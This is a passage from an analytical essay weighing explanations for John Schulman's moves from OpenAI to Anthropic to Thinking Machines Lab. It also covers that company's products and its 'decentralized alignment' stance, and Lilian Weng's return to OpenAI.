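Thinking Machines described itself as a research and product company that wanted to make AI more widely understood and easier to customise, so its stated purpose was not mainly alignment. It said that knowledge of how the most advanced systems are trained was concentrated in the top laboratories, and that people still found these systems hard to adapt to their "needs and values".

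Thinking Machines Lab launched its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning language models, or training an existing model further on new examples or rewards. Customers choose a model whose trained parameters are public and send in their training jobs, which the company runs on its computers. Fine-tuning is close to the post-training work Schulman did at OpenAI. Alignment researchers can use such a service for experiments, but businesses can also use it to improve a sales assistant.

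In July 2026 the company released its own model, Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. Anyone may download and modify it. The company released a smaller version the same month and another model, Inkling 2 Mini, in November.

Releasing models this way is hard to reconcile with two precautions Schulman had discussed with Patel in May 2024, close monitoring and limits on the scale of a release. A company can't monitor or recall a model that other people run on their own machines. But he was talking about much more dangerous systems than Inkling. Press reports ranked Inkling behind the best Chinese models that were already free to download, so it probably gave few people abilities they couldn't have got elsewhere.

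Thinking Machines gave its fullest statement of its views on alignment in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published in July 2026. This is a company document, so it doesn't necessarily reflect Schulman's own views. It proposes "decentralized alignment". The company objects that a handful of laboratories now decide the values of AI for everyone, and warns that any such centre becomes "a locus of power to be captured", even if it is well run. Each laboratory also uses its last flagship model to produce training data and rewards for the next one, so the new model inherits the old one's character and every customer gets the same result.

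Thinking Machines wants organisations and individuals to train their own values into a model's parameters. It argues that written instructions change a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. Making a shared model change deeply in response to instructions would be worse, because attackers could change it that way too. The company concedes that people who can change a model deeply can also change it for harmful purposes. It says it is researching ways to make models safer without taking away ownership, but does not explain how that would work.

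The Superalignment team worked on a different problem, which was how to control a system much smarter than people, regardless of whose values it was supposed to have. Letting every company train its own model does not solve that problem and could make it harder, since many more people would have to get it right. Having many models might help with a separate danger, that whoever controls one dominant system could impose their values on everyone else.

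The move connects more closely to Schulman's earlier worry that firms without people in charge might outcompete the rest. His employer now argues that firms run by people can win. It says useful knowledge is mostly local and unwritten, like a chef's or a shopkeeper's, and changes constantly as people work. In its view, AI can advance without people in chess and mathematics because the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden, but most work is not like that. If this is right, the regulation Schulman thought might be necessary would matter less. But the company sells customisation, so it has a commercial reason to believe this.

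In September 2026, Schulman joined two other researchers on Patel's podcast to discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Patel asked what technical obstacle would most likely be the reason if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Schulman answered that progress might keep getting held up wherever models were weakest, such as judgment or checking their own work. He said that people greet each new model as AGI, but after a month or so "it starts to feel dumb", and that a model that writes far more code than a person still "doesn't make you 100X more productive".

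He was explaining a scenario Patel had asked him to suppose, not forecasting slow progress. But he did name some of the weaknesses he could not specify in 2024. The nine chapter titles in the 2026 discussion cover subjects such as Chinese laboratories, training data and whether reinforcement learning on long tasks will produce AGI, and none mentions alignment or safety. Patel chose the topic, but two years earlier he and Schulman had spent much of their time on how to deploy AGI safely.

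Alignment has therefore remained part of Schulman's professional life but not its main focus, although readers of his August 2024 departure note would have expected it to be.

### What the second move does to each explanation

Anthropic's origins encouraged people to see it as a place for OpenAI staff who were worried about safety. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, described it in April 2025 as a rival started by "an earlier wave of departing OpenAI safety staff". When OpenAI's head of alignment went there, it was natural to suppose that he had left over safety too.

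His quick exit from Anthropic counts against the idea that he left OpenAI because he thought it was dangerous. If he had, he would have had good reason to stay at Anthropic or to move to another company devoted to safety. Instead, he left for a startup that had no published safety policy and did not yet have a name. He may still have thought Anthropic was safer than OpenAI, but if so, that was not enough to keep him there.

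Schulman's decision to join Thinking Machines Lab makes it even less likely that he left OpenAI in protest over alignment research. Murati was reportedly involved in refusing the Superalignment team computing power, and Bob McGrew, who delivered the refusals, became an adviser to her startup. If Schulman had been angry about how OpenAI treated alignment research, it would be odd for him to work with them. He could have blamed Altman, who was Murati's boss, but then the protest would have been about Altman and not simply about resources.

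The second move also raises doubts about Schulman's own explanation. He had gone to Anthropic for alignment work but left after five months for a company with other priorities. Anthropic does not seem to have disappointed him, since he praised its research environment and people. Either alignment mattered less to him than his note suggested, or he meant what he wrote and then found something he wanted more.

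The other reasons in his note are more convincing. Five months is long enough to gain some new perspectives. A small new company could also offer plenty of technical work, although a chief scientist may spend much of his time directing other people. If he mainly wanted to stop managing a large organisation and build things again, both moves make sense.

Others at OpenAI also wanted to return to technical work. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over its preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, in July 2024. In April 2025, Obsolete reported that he had stepped down to become an "intern" on a healthcare team. He wrote that management had left him "more and more disconnected from code and hands-on work" and that he was "back to building". His case makes Schulman's wish for hands-on work more believable. But like Brockman, he found such a role without leaving OpenAI, and his new job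 was not mainly about safety.

A third explanation is that people in this field follow former colleagues and new ventures. Schulman joined Leike at Anthropic, then moved to a company led by Murati. Its founding team also included Barret Zoph, formerly OpenAI's vice president for post-training, and by its launch it had hired about 30 researchers and engineers from competitors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could offer Schulman a founding role in 2025, and this one probably came with a large stake. Investors valued the company at $12 billion that July.

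This explanation fits both moves fairly well, but partly because it would fit almost any move. The leading AI companies have hired from each other for years, so a senior researcher will have former colleagues wherever he goes. The explanation also doesn't rule out a concern about safety, because people who share that concern may want to work together. It would be more convincing if Schulman had said he left because of Murati or Zoph.

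On balance, a safety protest and a settled commitment to alignment both look less likely as Schulman's reasons for leaving OpenAI, now that he has moved to Thinking Machines Lab, than they did in August 2024. The move does little to decide between them, because either reason would have led people to expect him to stay longer at Anthropic.

### Lilian Weng's return to OpenAI

Lilian Weng, who led safety systems at OpenAI, left in November 2024 and also joined Murati's startup, as a cofounder. Obsolete listed her beside Schulman in what it called an "exodus of leadership and safety staff". It also noted that only two of the five staff experts named to OpenAI's safety committee in May 2024 still held the same or similar roles by April 2025. Schulman and Weng had left, and OpenAI had moved Aleksander Madry to work on AI reasoning.

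Constantin (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, reports that Weng stepped down from Thinking Machines on 28 July 2026. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before, and that the stress and workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically". OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was returning to the company to work on recursive self-improvement.

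People who worry about losing control of AI regard self-improvement as one of the most dangerous things a laboratory can pursue. If Weng had left OpenAI because she thought it was reckless, she probably would not have returned to work on self-improvement unless she or the company had changed. She might have gone back to make the work safer, but Constantin describes the job as using AI models to build better ones. Her return is therefore evidence against the idea that she left in protest.

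Zoph and Luke Metz, another member of the startup's founding team, had already returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Schulman was still chief scientist that September, about 19 months after joining and more than three times as long as he spent at Anthropic. He had a senior post and a company to build, which was reason enough to stay, though supporters of the exodus reading could take this as a sign that he did not want to work for Altman again.

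### The limits of hindsight

Murati was still OpenAI's chief technology officer when Schulman announced that he was leaving. She resigned about seven weeks later, and according to Goldman she was in talks that October to raise over $100 million. Unless the two had already made plans, and there is no sign that they had, her startup was not an option in August 2024, when he was choosing between OpenAI, Anthropic and any other options he had. His preference for her startup over Anthropic in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how he had compared Anthropic with OpenAI.

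The same caution applies to what OpenAI did after he left. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company fired three people for a "breach of trust" and that they accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Critics may reasonably cite that dispute when judging OpenAI in 2026, but Schulman could not have known about it in 2024, when he wrote that the company's leaders were committed to alignment research.
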